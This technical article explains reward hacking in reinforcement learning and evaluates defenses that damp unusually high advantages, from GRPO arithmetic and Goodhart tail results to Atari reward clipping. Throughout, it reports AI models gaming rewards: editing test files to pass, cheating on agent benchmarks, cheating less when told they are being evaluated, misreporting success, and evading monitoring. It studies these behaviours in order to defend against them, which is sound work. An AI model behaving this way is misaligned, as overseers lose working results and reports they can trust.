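# Downweighting Unusually High Advantages as a Defense Against Reward Exploitation

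## How training reinforces an exploit, and where it can be weakened

In reinforcement learning, a model makes many attempts at a task, a program scores each attempt, and a training algorithm adjusts the model to make attempts like the high-scoring ones more likely. Game-playing programs learn this way, using the game's points as the score. Developers of large language models use reinforcement learning to teach programming, where the score usually comes from automated tests, and to teach helpful conversation, where it comes from a second model that predicts which answers people prefer.

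No such score captures exactly what the designers want. A program can pass a test because it solves the problem or because it contains the expected output. NIST, the US standards agency, uses the term "reward hacking" for models converging on unintended solutions that earn a high reward. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026) describes an early case in which a boat in a racing game circled to collect power-ups and never finished the race. More recently, OpenAI built a reward model to give ChatGPT a "nerdy" personality, but it also scored answers higher when they mentioned goblins and similar creatures. The trained models mentioned these creatures more, and OpenAI then used such answers to train further models.

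A reward exploit often starts as one odd attempt that scores far above those around it, and the standard algorithms respond with a large update. One family of defenses limits how much such an outlier can change the model, without fixing the flaw it exploits.

### From a score to an update

The model in training is a *policy*, a probability distribution $\pi_\phi(y \mid x)$ over responses $y$ to a prompt $x$, with parameters $\phi$. A *rollout* is one response sampled from the policy during training. Training maximizes the *proxy reward* $r(x,y)$. *True quality* is what the designers want, and it does not appear in the training loop. An *exploit* is a response that earns a high proxy reward through a flaw in the reward, while a *legitimate answer* earns its reward in the intended way.

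For open-ended tasks the proxy reward usually comes from a learned reward model. Ono, Ackermann and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, set out the standard recipe. Annotators see two responses to the same prompt and pick one. A network then learns to score the winner $y_w$ above the loser $y_l$ by minimizing

$$-\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big),$$

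where $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. A gap of 2 points corresponds to a predicted 88% chance that people prefer the higher-scoring response. Only gaps enter the formula. Adding 100 to every score would change nothing, so a raw score means little until something is subtracted from it.

That something is the *baseline*, the score to expect for this prompt, and the difference is the *advantage*, $A = r - b$. For $K$ rollouts $y_1, \dots, y_K$ on one prompt, the policy gradient is

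$$\nabla_\phi J = \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{j=1}^{K} A_j \, \nabla_\phi \log \pi_\phi(y_j \mid x)\Big].$$

The gradient of the log-probability is the direction in parameter space that makes rollout $j$ more likely. The advantage scales the step in that direction, and a negative advantage reverses it. Ono and colleagues show that a small step on one rollout's term alone changes that rollout's log-probability by roughly $\eta A_j \lVert \nabla_\phi \log \pi_\phi(y_j \mid x) \rVert^2$, where $\eta$ is the step size. The squared norm cannot be negative, so the sign of the advantage alone determines whether the rollout becomes more or less likely.

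Two algorithms account for most of the experiments on language models. Group relative policy optimization (GRPO) samples several rollouts for the same prompt and lets the group supply its own baseline:

$$A_j = \frac{r_j - \operatorname{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_K)}{\operatorname{std}(r_1,\dots,r_K)}.$$

A variant named Dr.GRPO, which Ono and colleagues use, drops the division by the standard deviation and keeps only the subtraction. Proximal policy optimization (PPO) is older and normally takes its baseline from a *critic*, a further network that predicts the reward. Its main contribution is a limit on the step. Let $\rho$ be the probability of a sampled action under the updated policy divided by its probability under the policy that sampled it. PPO maximizes

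$$\mathbb{E}\big[\min\big(\rho A,\; \operatorname{clip}(\rho,\, 1-\epsilon,\, 1+\epsilon)\, A\big)\big].$$

With $\epsilon = 0.2$ and a positive advantage, the objective stops rising once the action has become 20% more likely, so there is no incentive to raise its probability further in that round. GRPO also uses this clipped objective.

Most pipelines for language models subtract a KL penalty from the reward. The penalty is $\beta$ times the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the policy has moved from a reference policy, usually the model before reinforcement learning. The reasoning is that a reward model is most reliable on text resembling its training data, so the policy should stay close to the text it started with.

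### One exploit in a group of eight

Take a hard programming prompt and eight rollouts. Seven are honest failures and score 0. The eighth alters the test file so that every test passes, and it scores 1. The group mean is 0.125. Subtracting it gives the exploit an advantage of 0.875 and each failure an advantage of −0.125. The update pushes the exploit up seven times as hard as it pushes any single failure down. (GRPO's division by the standard deviation would enlarge all eight numbers by the same factor.)

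Training can't reinforce an exploit until the policy samples it. If the policy produces the exploit once in a hundred rollouts, a group of eight rollouts contains at least one exploit about 8% of the time, and a group of 64 about 47% of the time. *SimHack* (2026), a study of when reward hacking sets in during training on coding tasks, found that it can start earlier with more rollouts per prompt. Developers want the extra rollouts because they also turn up rare correct solutions.

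After the first few updates the exploit turns up more often, and the arithmetic of the group shifts:

| Exploits among the eight | Advantage of each exploit | Advantage of each failure | Sum of positive advantages |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.875 | −0.125 | 0.875 |
| 4 | 0.5 | −0.5 | 2 |
| 7 | 0.125 | −0.875 | 0.875 |
| 8 | 0 | (none left) | 0 |

As exploits become more common, each one's advantage shrinks, but their combined effect on the policy grows until they make up half the group. An exploit therefore gets an unusually large advantage only early on, while it is rare. By the time it dominates, its score no longer stands out, and a defense aimed at outliers has little left to act on. In the last row, all eight rollouts exploit the flaw, so every advantage is zero and the policy learns nothing from this prompt. A legitimate answer at that point would also score 1 and get an advantage of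 zero.

An exploit earns a smaller advantage when more of the other rollouts solve the problem legitimately. Suppose six of the eight rollouts solve it properly, one exploits the tests and one fails. The mean reward is now 0.875 and the exploit's advantage is 0.125, a seventh of what it was on the hard prompt. This may explain why hacking in *SimHack* began earlier under a curriculum that ran from easy problems to difficult ones than under many other orderings. *SimHack* suggests this is because difficult prompts are concentrated late in training, where correct rollouts are rare and compete only weakly with any exploit the policy has found.

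A strong enough KL penalty can stop an exploit from taking over, but it also holds back legitimate answers that earn the same reward. The policy that exactly maximizes reward minus the penalty multiplies each response's reference probability by $e^{r/\beta}$, where $r$ is the response's reward and $\beta$ is the penalty's weight, and then rescales so that the total is 1. If an exploit starts at 1% and scores 1 while everything else scores 0, it ends at 99.6% with $\beta = 0.1$ and at 2.7% with $\beta = 1$. A legitimate answer that started at 1% with a reward of 1 would also end at 2.7% with $\beta = 1$.

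An exploit that appears in one sample does not inevitably take over training. EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking* describes an environment with about 750 coding problems and 26 types of exploit, where the researchers found it harder than expected to produce hacking through reinforcement learning. They suspect that the Qwen 3 models they trained tend not to generalize hacking from one problem to another. The GPT-OSS models generalized it much more readily in supervised fine-tuning. The group-of-eight arithmetic covers only a single prompt, and how far an exploit spreads to other prompts depends on what the model generalizes.

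### How common reward hacking is in late 2026

Cheating rates in released models range from under 1% to more than half, depending on the model and on who is testing. The *Frontier Hazard Tracker* from Gray Swan, a company that tests AI models for hazards, reports how often 20 models cheated on ordinary tasks when run as agents, averaged over 25 scenarios. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs and Google's Gemini 4 Hydrogen in 18.6%. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) gives more results from the tracker: 4.1% for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5, 50.9% for xAI's Grok 4.7 and 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. The intervals are wide, such as 1.2% to 7.8% for Opus 5.5.

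The leading models do worse on some other tests. The pseudonymous researcher peralice (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, found cheating rates of about 10% for Fable 5.2 and 30% for Opus 5.5 on a benchmark still in development. In one environment, Fable's rate fell from 34% to 7% when the prompt opened by stating that the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behavior. Peralice calls these results very tentative, but they suggest that a low rate on a public test may not hold elsewhere. Cheating rates also depend on the setting. In experiments with six frontier models, Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, told agents that work passing the visible tests would count as accepted, and 33% cheated in the first round. Severe cases are rarer in ordinary use. Zhang (2026), in *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the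 wild*, examined 8,600 real coding sessions and found serious misrepresentation of success in around 2% and serious evasion of monitoring in a similar share.

These figures describe finished models, so they mostly cannot show what training contributed. The closest thing to a controlled comparison is between two models from the Chinese developer DeepSeek. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of failures in language-model evaluation, reports that a benchmark of tool-using agents found an exploit rate of 0.6% for DeepSeek-V3 and 13.9% for R1-Zero, a version of V3 tuned by reinforcement learning. The survey treats this difference as suggestive, which seems right for one pair of models.

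### Measuring true quality with a gold model

To tell whether a defense works, researchers need a measure of true quality that is kept out of training. Hidden tests can provide this for code. For open-ended text, the natural measure is human judgment, which is expensive to collect at the scale these experiments need.

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) replaced human labelers with a 6-billion-parameter reward model, which they called the gold model, and treated its scores as the truth. They labeled 100,000 pairs of responses according to which response the gold model scored higher, then trained proxy reward models of 3 million to 3 billion parameters on those labels. When they optimized a policy against each proxy, the proxy score kept rising, but the gold score rose to a peak and then fell.

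For reinforcement learning with PPO, they fitted the gold score with

$$R(d) = d\,(a - c \log d),$$

where $d$ is the square root of the KL divergence from the initial policy, and $a$ and $c$ are constants fitted for each proxy. On this curve the gold score peaks at $d = e^{a/c - 1}$ and is back where it started at about 2.7 times that distance. Larger proxies had a smaller $c$ and so a later, higher peak. More preference data also helped, though below roughly 2,000 comparisons the proxies barely beat chance.

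A finding by Gao and colleagues bears directly on every defense that slows a policy down. When they varied the strength of the KL penalty, the gold score depended only on how far the policy had moved from its starting point. A stronger penalty made the run settle earlier on the same curve of gold score against distance, without improving the curve. They liken the effect to early stopping and warn that the result may be sensitive to their training settings.

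The gold model is also a learned network, and in this experiment it has the same architecture as the proxies, so an exploit that works on both would be counted as true quality. The design has still become a standard test bed because it is inexpensive and scores every rollout. Ono and colleagues use it to compare defenses on summarization and instruction following.

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, rebuilt the experiment with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters, trained on up to 300,000 comparisons. Their interest was in how far a given amount of preference data allows a policy to move before further optimization stops paying. In their theoretical model, the gain in true quality cannot exceed

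$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \log(1+2pM)\}},$$

where $K$ is now the KL budget, $M$ the number of comparisons, $p$ the fraction of all responses that are relevant to a given prompt, and $\sigma$ the spread of gold rewards. A square-root-of-logarithm law of this kind fitted their measurements closely, with $R^2$ between 97% and 99%. The logarithm is severe. Raising $pM$ from a thousand to a million lifts the data's ceiling on the gain by only about 38%. More preference data is thus a slow remedy, which adds to the appeal of changing the update instead. The experiments used best-of-$N$ sampling (draw $N$ responses, keep the one the proxy likes best) and direct reweighting of the reference policy, so they bear on how much total optimization a proxy can take and leave open which rollouts do the damage.

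### Six places to weaken the exploit

Between the exploit's score and the change in the policy there are several quantities that a designer can alter:

- The reward. A cap or a flattening curve can shrink an extreme score before the algorithm compares it with anything.
- The baseline. A different reference score changes how far above its group the exploit appears to be.
- The scale. The number that divides the centered rewards sets how large an outlier's advantage comes out.
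- The advantage. A bound can apply here directly, after the subtraction and the division.
- The sample's weight. A factor between 0 and 1 can multiply one rollout's term in the gradient, and it can draw on evidence other than the score.
- The size of the update. A limit such as PPO's restrains how far the policy moves in one round.

In *Reducing Reward Hacking by Localizing Bad Behavior Instead of Penalizing It*, Hu, Ward and colleagues (2026) let the policy learn from rollouts that a monitor flags as hacks, but confine that learning to a designated set of parameters, which they remove after training. This defense does not rely on downweighting. So far they have tried it on small models with simple monitors.

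Each of the six should be judged by whether it weakens exploits in particular or slows all learning. Under plain gradient ascent, halving every advantage in the group of eight slows the spread of the exploit, but also that of every legitimate answer in the batch. A chart of exploits against training steps would show an improvement, which would disappear in a longer run. Under Adam, the optimizer in common use, even the delay might not appear, because Adam largely cancels a uniform change of scale. A fairer test is to compare the true quality of two policies at the same proxy reward or the same KL divergence. Neither basis for comparison is perfect. Gao and colleagues caution that KL divergence grows at very different rates under different optimization methods, so equal divergence need not mean equal optimization.

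Rare successes are the hard case because they can produce the same advantages as an exploit. Suppose the eighth rollout had actually solved a problem that the policy almost never solves. The rewards would still be one 1 and seven 0s, and the advantages would still be 0.875 and −0.125. A rule that depends only on these numbers can't weaken the exploit without also weakening the solution.

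## Does an unusually high score indicate an exploit?

A defense that shrinks outliers assumes that an extreme score overstates a response's quality by more than an ordinary score does. Whether that is true depends on how the proxy reward goes wrong. Write it as

$$r = q + e,$$

where $q$ is true quality and $e$ is the error, with both averaging zero across the policy's responses.

### When the top score is still the best bet

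Suppose quality and error are independent and both follow a Gaussian (bell-shaped) distribution. The expected quality of a response that scores $r$ is then

$$\mathbb{E}[q \mid r] = \frac{\sigma_q^2}{\sigma_q^2 + \sigma_e^2}\, r,$$

where $\sigma_q^2$ and $\sigma_e^2$ are the variances of quality and error. With equal variances the fraction is one half. A response that scores 4 has an expected quality of 2, and the other 2 points are luck. A response that scores 2 has an expected quality of 1. The higher score contains more luck, but on average it still belongs to the better response. The correct adjustment is to halve every score. That halves every advantage too, which only slows all learning, and GRPO's division by the standard deviation cancels even that.

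Decision analysts call the luck in the top score the optimizer's curse. *The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) showed that someone who picks the option with the highest estimated value should expect disappointment, even if every estimate is unbiased, because the choice favors options whose errors happened to be positive. *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It*, a forum essay, quotes a textbook example by Russell and Norvig in which all the options are equally good and the errors have a standard deviation of 1. The highest estimate is too high by 0.85 on average with three options, and by about 2 with 30. Smith and Winkler propose using Bayes' rule to combine each estimate with a prior expectation, which pulls high estimates down.

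This correction changes the ranking only if some estimates are noisier than others. A commenter on the essay gives an example with ten boxes of coins. One box has an exact label, which reads 50. The labels on the other nine can be off by up to 19 coins in either direction, and the highest of them reads 60. Those nine boxes each hold 45 coins, so the box marked 50 is the better choice. To know this in advance, the chooser has to know which labels are noisy, and can't tell that from the number 60.

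### Heavy-tailed error

The picture changes if the error occasionally takes enormous values. A distribution is heavy-tailed if the probability of extreme values falls more slowly than any exponential. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, proved that if the error is heavy-tailed (in a slightly strengthened sense) and independent of quality, and quality has a sufficiently lighter tail, then

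$$\lim_{t \to \infty} \mathbb{E}[q \mid r \ge t] = \mathbb{E}[q].$$

If the error in the score has a heavy enough tail, the highest-scoring responses are, at the extreme, no better on average than a random response, because a huge score most probably comes from one huge error on a response of ordinary quality. If the error's tail instead falls off faster than any exponential and quality has no upper limit, expected quality grows without bound as the score rises.

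The table shows both cases, with true quality drawn from $N(0,1)$, the Gaussian with mean 0 and variance 1. The Gaussian error is also drawn from $N(0,1)$, and the heavy-tailed error from Student's $t$ distribution with three degrees of freedom.

| Score | Expected quality, Gaussian error | Expected quality, heavy-tailed error |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.0 | 0.83 |
| 3 | 1.5 | 1.00 |
| 4 | 2.0 | 0.97 |
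| 6 | 3.0 | 0.70 |
| 10 | 5.0 | 0.41 |
| 20 | 10.0 | 0.20 |

When the error is heavy-tailed, a response that scores 20 has lower expected quality than one that scores 2, so a rule that damps extreme scores is justified. The rule should shrink the advantage toward zero but not make it negative, because expected quality never drops below average in this model.

Kwa and colleagues also showed that a KL penalty may not help here. If the proxy reward is heavy-tailed, some policies earn an arbitrarily high average reward at an arbitrarily small KL divergence from the reference policy. Suppose the probability of a score above $t$ falls as $1/t^3$. A policy that behaves normally 999 times in 1,000, and otherwise produces a response scoring above 10,000, raises its average reward by about 10 or more, while true quality hardly changes. Its divergence is only about 0.02 nats (the unit of KL divergence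 with natural logarithms). Their proof shows that such policies exist, but they think training with a fixed penalty would more likely drive reward and divergence up together.

They then looked for heavy tails in two open reward models, Starling 7B-alpha and one built on Pythia 1.4B. They scored 30,000 sequences of random tokens with each model, and used Starling to score 16,000 texts written by Llama 7B-chat. Pythia's scores on random tokens and Starling's scores on Llama's text both looked roughly Gaussian, but an outlier made Starling's scores on random tokens ambiguous. An adversarial search for high-scoring sequences also found nothing alarming. The best sequence scored about 1.9 points above Llama's average, but it was so improbable that a policy producing it 1% of the time would diverge by 13.35 nats and gain about 0.02 in average reward.

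These measurements count against the heavy-tail argument for damping, at least for those two models. They don't rule out harm at the top of the range, since Gao and colleagues saw the gold score fall with similar reward models. Kwa and colleagues suspect the error depends on quality, which would break the independence assumption. They give an example in which quality follows $N(0,1)$ and the error has a standard deviation of 2 for responses with quality between −1 and 1, but is zero for all others. Extreme scores then come almost entirely from that middle group, even though every distribution is light-tailed.

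El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, reached a similar conclusion about tails by a separate proof, and distinguished cases where further optimization is useless from cases where it is harmful. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) drops the assumption that error is independent of the goal, and finds that optimization can then do harm even with light tails. Gui, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Whether or Where?*, show that this happens if the error is Gaussian but its spread is largest among poor responses. Expected quality at extreme scores then falls below the average. In one of their simulations, a proxy with this kind of error failed at the highest scores even though its rank accuracy was 0.828. A negative advantage would be appropriate in this case, though it never is under the independent-error model.

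### A small group of exploits

Exploits are probably better described as a separate population than as extreme draws from one error distribution. Suppose 99% of responses are legitimate, with scores from $N(0,1)$, and 1% are exploits, with scores from $N(5,1)$. By Bayes' rule, the odds that a response with score $r$ is an exploit are

$$\frac{0.01}{0.99}\, e^{5r - 12.5}.$$

We can turn this into expected quality by assuming that half of a legitimate score reflects quality, as in the equal-variance case, and that an exploit has zero quality.

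| Score | Chance of an exploit | Expected quality |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.08% | 1.00 |
| 3 | 11% | 1.34 |
| 4 | 95% | 0.10 |
| 5 | 99.96% | 0.00 |

As an answer's score rises from 3 to 4, it goes from probably legitimate to almost certainly an exploit. At about 3.4, it is equally likely to be either. A cutoff there would catch 94% of exploits and only about 3 in 10,000 legitimate answers. If high scores indicated exploits this reliably in practice, damping outliers would do very little harm to learning from legitimate answers.

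The result depends heavily on the gap between the two groups. If exploits center on 2 instead of 5, the break-even score barely changes, to 3.3, but only about 10% of exploits score above it. The rest are mixed in with good legitimate answers. The formula requires both the size of the gap and how common exploits are, and a developer who doesn't know what the exploits look like won't know either number.

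A high score does not always produce a high advantage. In the original mixture, an exploit that scores 5 lies 4.4 standard deviations above the mean. Once exploits make up half the responses, the same score lies only 0.9 standard deviations above the mean, even though it is stronger evidence of an exploit than before. A cutoff on the standardized advantage would therefore miss an exploit that a cutoff on the raw score would still catch.

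### Pass/fail rewards

With a pass/fail reward, an exploit and a correct answer both score 1, so the odds that a pass is an exploit depend only on how often the policy produces each. If a policy exploits the tests on a fraction $p_x$ of its attempts and solves the problem properly on a fraction $p_c$, the chance that a passing response is an exploit is

$$\frac{p_x}{p_x + p_c}.$$

Suppose 1% of attempts are exploits. If the policy legitimately solves a prompt in 60% of attempts, 1.6% of passes are exploits. That share rises to 9% if it solves the prompt in 10% of attempts, and to 91% if it solves it once in 1,000 attempts. A pass on a harder prompt is therefore more likely to be an exploit, and it also has a larger advantage. So across many prompts, a large advantage is some evidence of an exploit, provided that exploits are about as common on hard prompts as on easy ones.

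An unusually high score isn't much use for filtering out exploits. In a group of eight, a lone pass has an advantage of 0.875 whether the policy solves the problem one time in ten or one time in a thousand. A rule that downweights those passes would mostly slow learning on hard prompts, where correct answers are most valuable. Methods such as SignCert-PO therefore weigh a rollout by evidence other than its score.

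### A case where the top advantages went to bad text

The most direct evidence for the premise comes from on-policy distillation. In this method a student model writes responses and a teacher model grades every token (a word or part of a word) by how probable it finds it. The advantage of a token is

$$A_t = \log \pi_T(y_t) - \log \pi_S(y_t),$$

where $\pi_T$ and $\pi_S$ are the probabilities that the teacher and the student give to token $y_t$ after the preceding text. The teacher plays the part of the reward model here, so this is not the group-relative advantage of GRPO.

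*Gains and Collapse in On-Policy Distillation* (Cui, Yan and colleagues, 2026) compares two teacher–student pairs on competition mathematics. With JustRL-1.5B as the teacher, the student's accuracy rose from 20.9% to 37.1%. When Qwen3-4B taught Qwen3-1.7B-Base, the student collapsed. By the end of training, 99.4% of its responses reached the length limit and 38% were severely repetitive, although its accuracy rose from 0.2% to 5.4%.

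The researchers could see the problem before training began by ranking each untrained student's responses by average advantage and splitting them into ten equal groups. In the healthy pair, responses in the higher groups were more often correct and also shorter, and none was severely repetitive. In the pair that later collapsed, accuracy stayed near zero in every group, while length and repetition rose toward the top. One top-group response to a question about a morning walk consisted almost entirely of the fragment "T 10", repeated more than 2,000 times. The teacher itself almost never produces such text, and only 2.1% of its responses hit the length limit.

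A likely reason is that loops are easy to predict. At any point in a text, the average of $A_t$ over the student's possible next tokens equals minus the KL divergence between the two models, so it can't be above zero. Ordinary text therefore tends to have a negative average advantage. In a long loop, both models are nearly certain of the next token, so the advantage is close to zero, which is high enough to rank the response near the top. If this is right, the bad responses ranked high without large positive advantages, and a cap on large values would not have affected them.

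Cui and colleagues then tested whether the collapse depended on reinforcing these responses. They kept the teacher and training data the same but set the loss to zero for every response that hit the length limit or otherwise failed. They selected these responses by truncation, without using the advantage. The table gives average accuracy over four mathematics benchmarks.

| Teacher | Without masking | With masking | Change (points) |
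|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 10.16% | 13.24% | +3.08 |
| Qwen3-8B | 10.41% | 10.92% | +0.51 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 10.49% | 13.07% | +2.58 |

With the 4B teacher, accuracy improved even though only about 10% of responses still contributed to the update, and the student recovered from its early repetition. The gain with the 8B teacher is doubtful. Accuracy fell on two of the four benchmarks, though by only one and two responses out of 120. A student that had first been fine-tuned with supervision never collapsed and reached 16.38% with the 4B teacher, but it also started out stronger.

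This experiment supports removing bad responses from the update, but it doesn't show that a high advantage is a good way to find them. In the healthy pair, discarding the top tenth by advantage would have removed the group with the most correct and concise answers.

### A method that trusts the extremes

Policy filtration does the opposite of damping. In *Policy Filtration for RLHF to Mitigate Noise in Reward Models*, Zhang, Shen and colleagues (2024) sampled ten programs for each of 164 coding problems, grouped them by reward and measured how many in each group were correct. Over ten repetitions, the results barely changed at high and low rewards but varied a good deal in the middle. The same pattern appeared on four other benchmarks in code and mathematics.

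They concluded that PPO should learn mainly from the responses with the highest and lowest rewards. Their method, PF-PPO, samples several responses per prompt, ranks them by reward and trains on only some of them. To choose a filter, they grouped responses with similar rewards, averaged within each group, and computed $R^2$, the share of the variation in correctness that a straight-line fit on the reward explains. The table compares four filters.

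| Responses used for training | $R^2$ before training | HumanEval | LeetCode Contest |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 0.886 | 80.2% | 29.8% |
| Best only | 0.454 | 75.8% | 16.8% |
| Best, plus a random other | 0.922 | 82.9% | 33.0% |
| Best and worst | 0.952 | 82.4% | 30.4% |

A softer version, which weighted each response by the cube of the size of its reward, also beat training on all responses. If the highest rewards had mostly gone to exploits, these methods should have lowered performance.

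The case for trusting high scores is weaker than it looks, because choosing responses from both ends of the range raises $R^2$ even when the reward is equally noisy everywhere. In the equal-variance Gaussian model, the score explains 50% of the variation in quality. If training keeps only responses that score exactly 2 or −2, in equal numbers, the figure rises to 67% with no change in the noise. Keeping only the best responses lowers $R^2$ because it narrows the range. Some of the scatter among middling scores is also ordinary sampling noise, because an average of passes and failures varies most when about half are passes.

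The training gains may also have other causes. On Ape210K, a set of Chinese school mathematics problems, PF-PPO scored 83.8% against 82.1% for standard PPO when the reward was based on checking the final answer against the known solution. This check produces few unreliable rewards to filter out. PF-PPO also sampled several responses per prompt, while standard PPO sampled one, which could account for some of the difference. For the coding results, Zhang and colleagues reported the best score from five epochs of training, so a late collapse would not have shown up.

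Zhang and colleagues also found mistakes that scored highly. One program for converting fractions to decimals combined two correct methods in a way that misplaced a bracket, but it still earned a high reward. They report that even GPT-4 had trouble spotting the error. A correct program got a low reward, apparently because it packed several operations into one line and was harder to read.

### What fills the top of the ranking

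Both findings can be true, because the top scores go to whichever group of responses has the heavier upper tail. Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada (2026), in *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems*, worked this out for picking the highest-scoring of $n$ responses. Let correct responses have Gaussian scores with mean $\mu_c$ and standard deviation $\sigma_c$, and wrong ones have mean $\mu_w$ and standard deviation $\sigma_w$. If correct responses score higher on average but wrong ones are more spread out, the best wrong score catches up with the best correct score at roughly

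$$n^\star = \exp\!\left(\frac{(\mu_c - \mu_w)^2}{2(\sigma_w - \sigma_c)^2}\right).$$

If the means differ by 1 and the standard deviations are 1 and 1.5, this happens at about 7 responses. If the second standard deviation is 1.25 instead, it happens at about 3,000. A reward model could therefore look reliable in an experiment with ten responses per prompt and fail in a much larger search.

Yano and colleagues found signs of this pattern in real reward models. They scored 10,000 responses for each of 2,878 pairs of a problem and a language model. Correct responses scored higher on average, but the scores of wrong responses often had higher variance.

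With smaller samples, failures at the top appear to be uncommon. Gui and colleagues tested 13 reward models on five tasks with 32 responses per prompt. The highest-scoring eighth of responses was less accurate than average in only six of the 65 model-task combinations, all in code generation. In one serious failure, choosing the best of 32 programs with a Starling 7B reward model lowered accuracy by 16.5 percentage points compared with choosing at random. Starling 7B-alpha is also the model whose scores on Llama's text looked light-tailed to Kwa and colleagues, so a light-tailed score distribution gives little protection against such failures.

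The match between the policy and the reward model is a better candidate explanation than code generation, which can't be the only cause because PF-PPO achieved its clearest gains there. Zhang and colleagues started from a policy already fine-tuned on good programs and trained the reward model on that policy's own responses. In the collapsing distillation run, an untuned base model produced loops that its teacher almost never writes, so good grades for ordinary text were a poor guide to how the teacher would grade a loop. The recovery with a fine-tuned student fits this account, but nobody has yet varied the match while holding everything else fixed.

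The amount of optimization also matters. *Chasing the Tail* (2025) reports calculations with proxies that rank most responses correctly but rank the very best in reverse order. The win rate looks acceptable while the policy stays close to its starting point, then collapses as the KL divergence grows. A small region of inaccurate scores can therefore determine the outcome once training has moved the policy into it.

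Before adopting a defense, a developer can check whether unusually high scores indicate exploits by labeling some responses for correctness and examining the top-scoring ones. Gui and colleagues used such labels to predict where a limit on the number of samples would help. The accuracy of top-scoring responses predicted this at 0.983, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, and ordinary ranking accuracy did about as well. The spread of the scores, which needs no labels, reached 0.355, statistically no better than chance. The check can miss rare flaws. By their bound, a flaw confined to the top 0.01% of scores can change the accuracy of best-of-32 selection by at most about 0.3 percentage points, too little to detect in a test of that size. Training could still produce responses that exploit the flaw and reinforce them.

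## Reward clipping in Atari games

The simplest way to limit an unusually high score is to cap it before the algorithm uses it. The best-known cap comes from early work on Atari games, where researchers used it to keep training stable and did not present it as a defense against exploits.

### The DQN rule

Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues (2013), in *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained neural networks to play seven games for the Atari 2600 console. Their algorithm, the deep Q-network (DQN), has no advantage in the policy-gradient sense. The network estimates $Q(s,a)$, the total future reward to expect after taking action $a$ in state $s$, and the agent usually takes the action with the highest estimate. Training moves each estimate toward the target

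$$y = r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s', a'),$$

where $r$ is the change in the game's score, $s'$ is the next state and $\gamma$ is a discount slightly below 1 that makes later rewards count for less. The size of the update depends on the error $y - Q(s,a)$, so a huge reward produces a huge update, much as a huge advantage does in PPO or GRPO.

Scores differ widely between games. A reward in Pong is never larger than 1, while a single ghost in Ms. Pac-Man can be worth 1,600 points. Mnih and colleagues therefore changed every positive reward to 1 and every negative reward to −1, and left zeros alone. Because Atari scores are whole numbers, this is the same as clipping to the interval from −1 to 1:

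$$r_{\text{clip}} = \max(-1, \min(1, r)).$$

DeepMind's researchers clipped rewards only while training DQN and tested the agents on the real game scores. Their 2015 version of DQN, which covered 49 games, also clipped rewards during training.

"Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning" says that clipping rewards limits the size of the error signal and makes it easier to use one learning rate for every game. It also acknowledges the drawback that the agent can't tell a large reward from a small one. The paper doesn't give preventing exploits as a reason for clipping, although it mentions that an earlier system had found strategies that exploited design flaws in several Atari games.

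The worry about stability was justified. In *Learning values across many orders of magnitude*, van Hasselt, Guez and colleagues (2016) note that doubling the size of the targets quadruples the updates to a network's lower layers. They also ran a small regression test in which most targets were below 1,024 but every thousandth was 65,535. Plain gradient descent worked best with a step size one tenth of the best one for normalized targets, so it learned the ordinary targets slowly.

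The 2015 version of DQN also clipped the error to the same interval, which slows the learning of a reliable exploit but, unlike reward clipping, doesn't reduce the value the algorithm eventually learns for it. Suppose an exploit reliably gives 1,600 points and the algorithm moves an estimate by 0.1 times the error. If only the error is clipped, the estimate rises by at most 0.1 per update and reaches 1,600 after about 16,000 updates. If the reward is clipped, the estimate settles at 1.

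### From total score to number of rewards

If every nonzero reward is at least 1, an agent trained on clipped rewards maximizes how often it scores and ignores how much. Suppose an agent in Ms. Pac-Man has time either to eat five pellets worth 25 points each or to catch one ghost worth 400. (The timing is invented, and the sum ignores discounting.)

| Option | Game score | Clipped reward |
|---|---|---|
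| Five pellets | 125 | 5 |
| One ghost | 400 | 1 |

In the game, the ghost is worth 3.2 times as much as the pellets, but after clipping the pellets are worth five times as much as the ghost. The pellets would still be worth five times as much if a glitch gave 10,000 points in place of the ghost's 400. In that sense clipping protects against a single enormous reward, but it would treat a legitimate 10,000-point bonus for finishing a level the same way.

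In *Observe and Look Further*, Pohlen, Piot and colleagues (2018) describe a version of bowling with one throw per game. Under clipping, any policy that always hits at least one pin is optimal, so the agent has no incentive to bowl a strike. *The Formalism-Implementation Gap in Reinforcement Learning Research* (2025) describes clipping as making the reward partially observable, since the agent can't distinguish rewards of 1 and 1,000, even though they can come from very different situations.

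Even so, agents trained this way played many games well. *Return-based Scaling* (2021) explains that collecting many rewards, regardless of their size, happens to fit the design of many Atari games. *On Inductive Biases in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2019) adds more generally that clipping works when the number of rewards is a good proxy for the true objective, but can lead to poor policies when it isn't.

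### What happened when researchers removed the clip

To train on real scores without losing stability, van Hasselt and colleagues developed Pop-Art. It keeps a running mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$ of the targets and trains the network on

$$\tilde{y} = \frac{y - \mu}{\sigma}.$$

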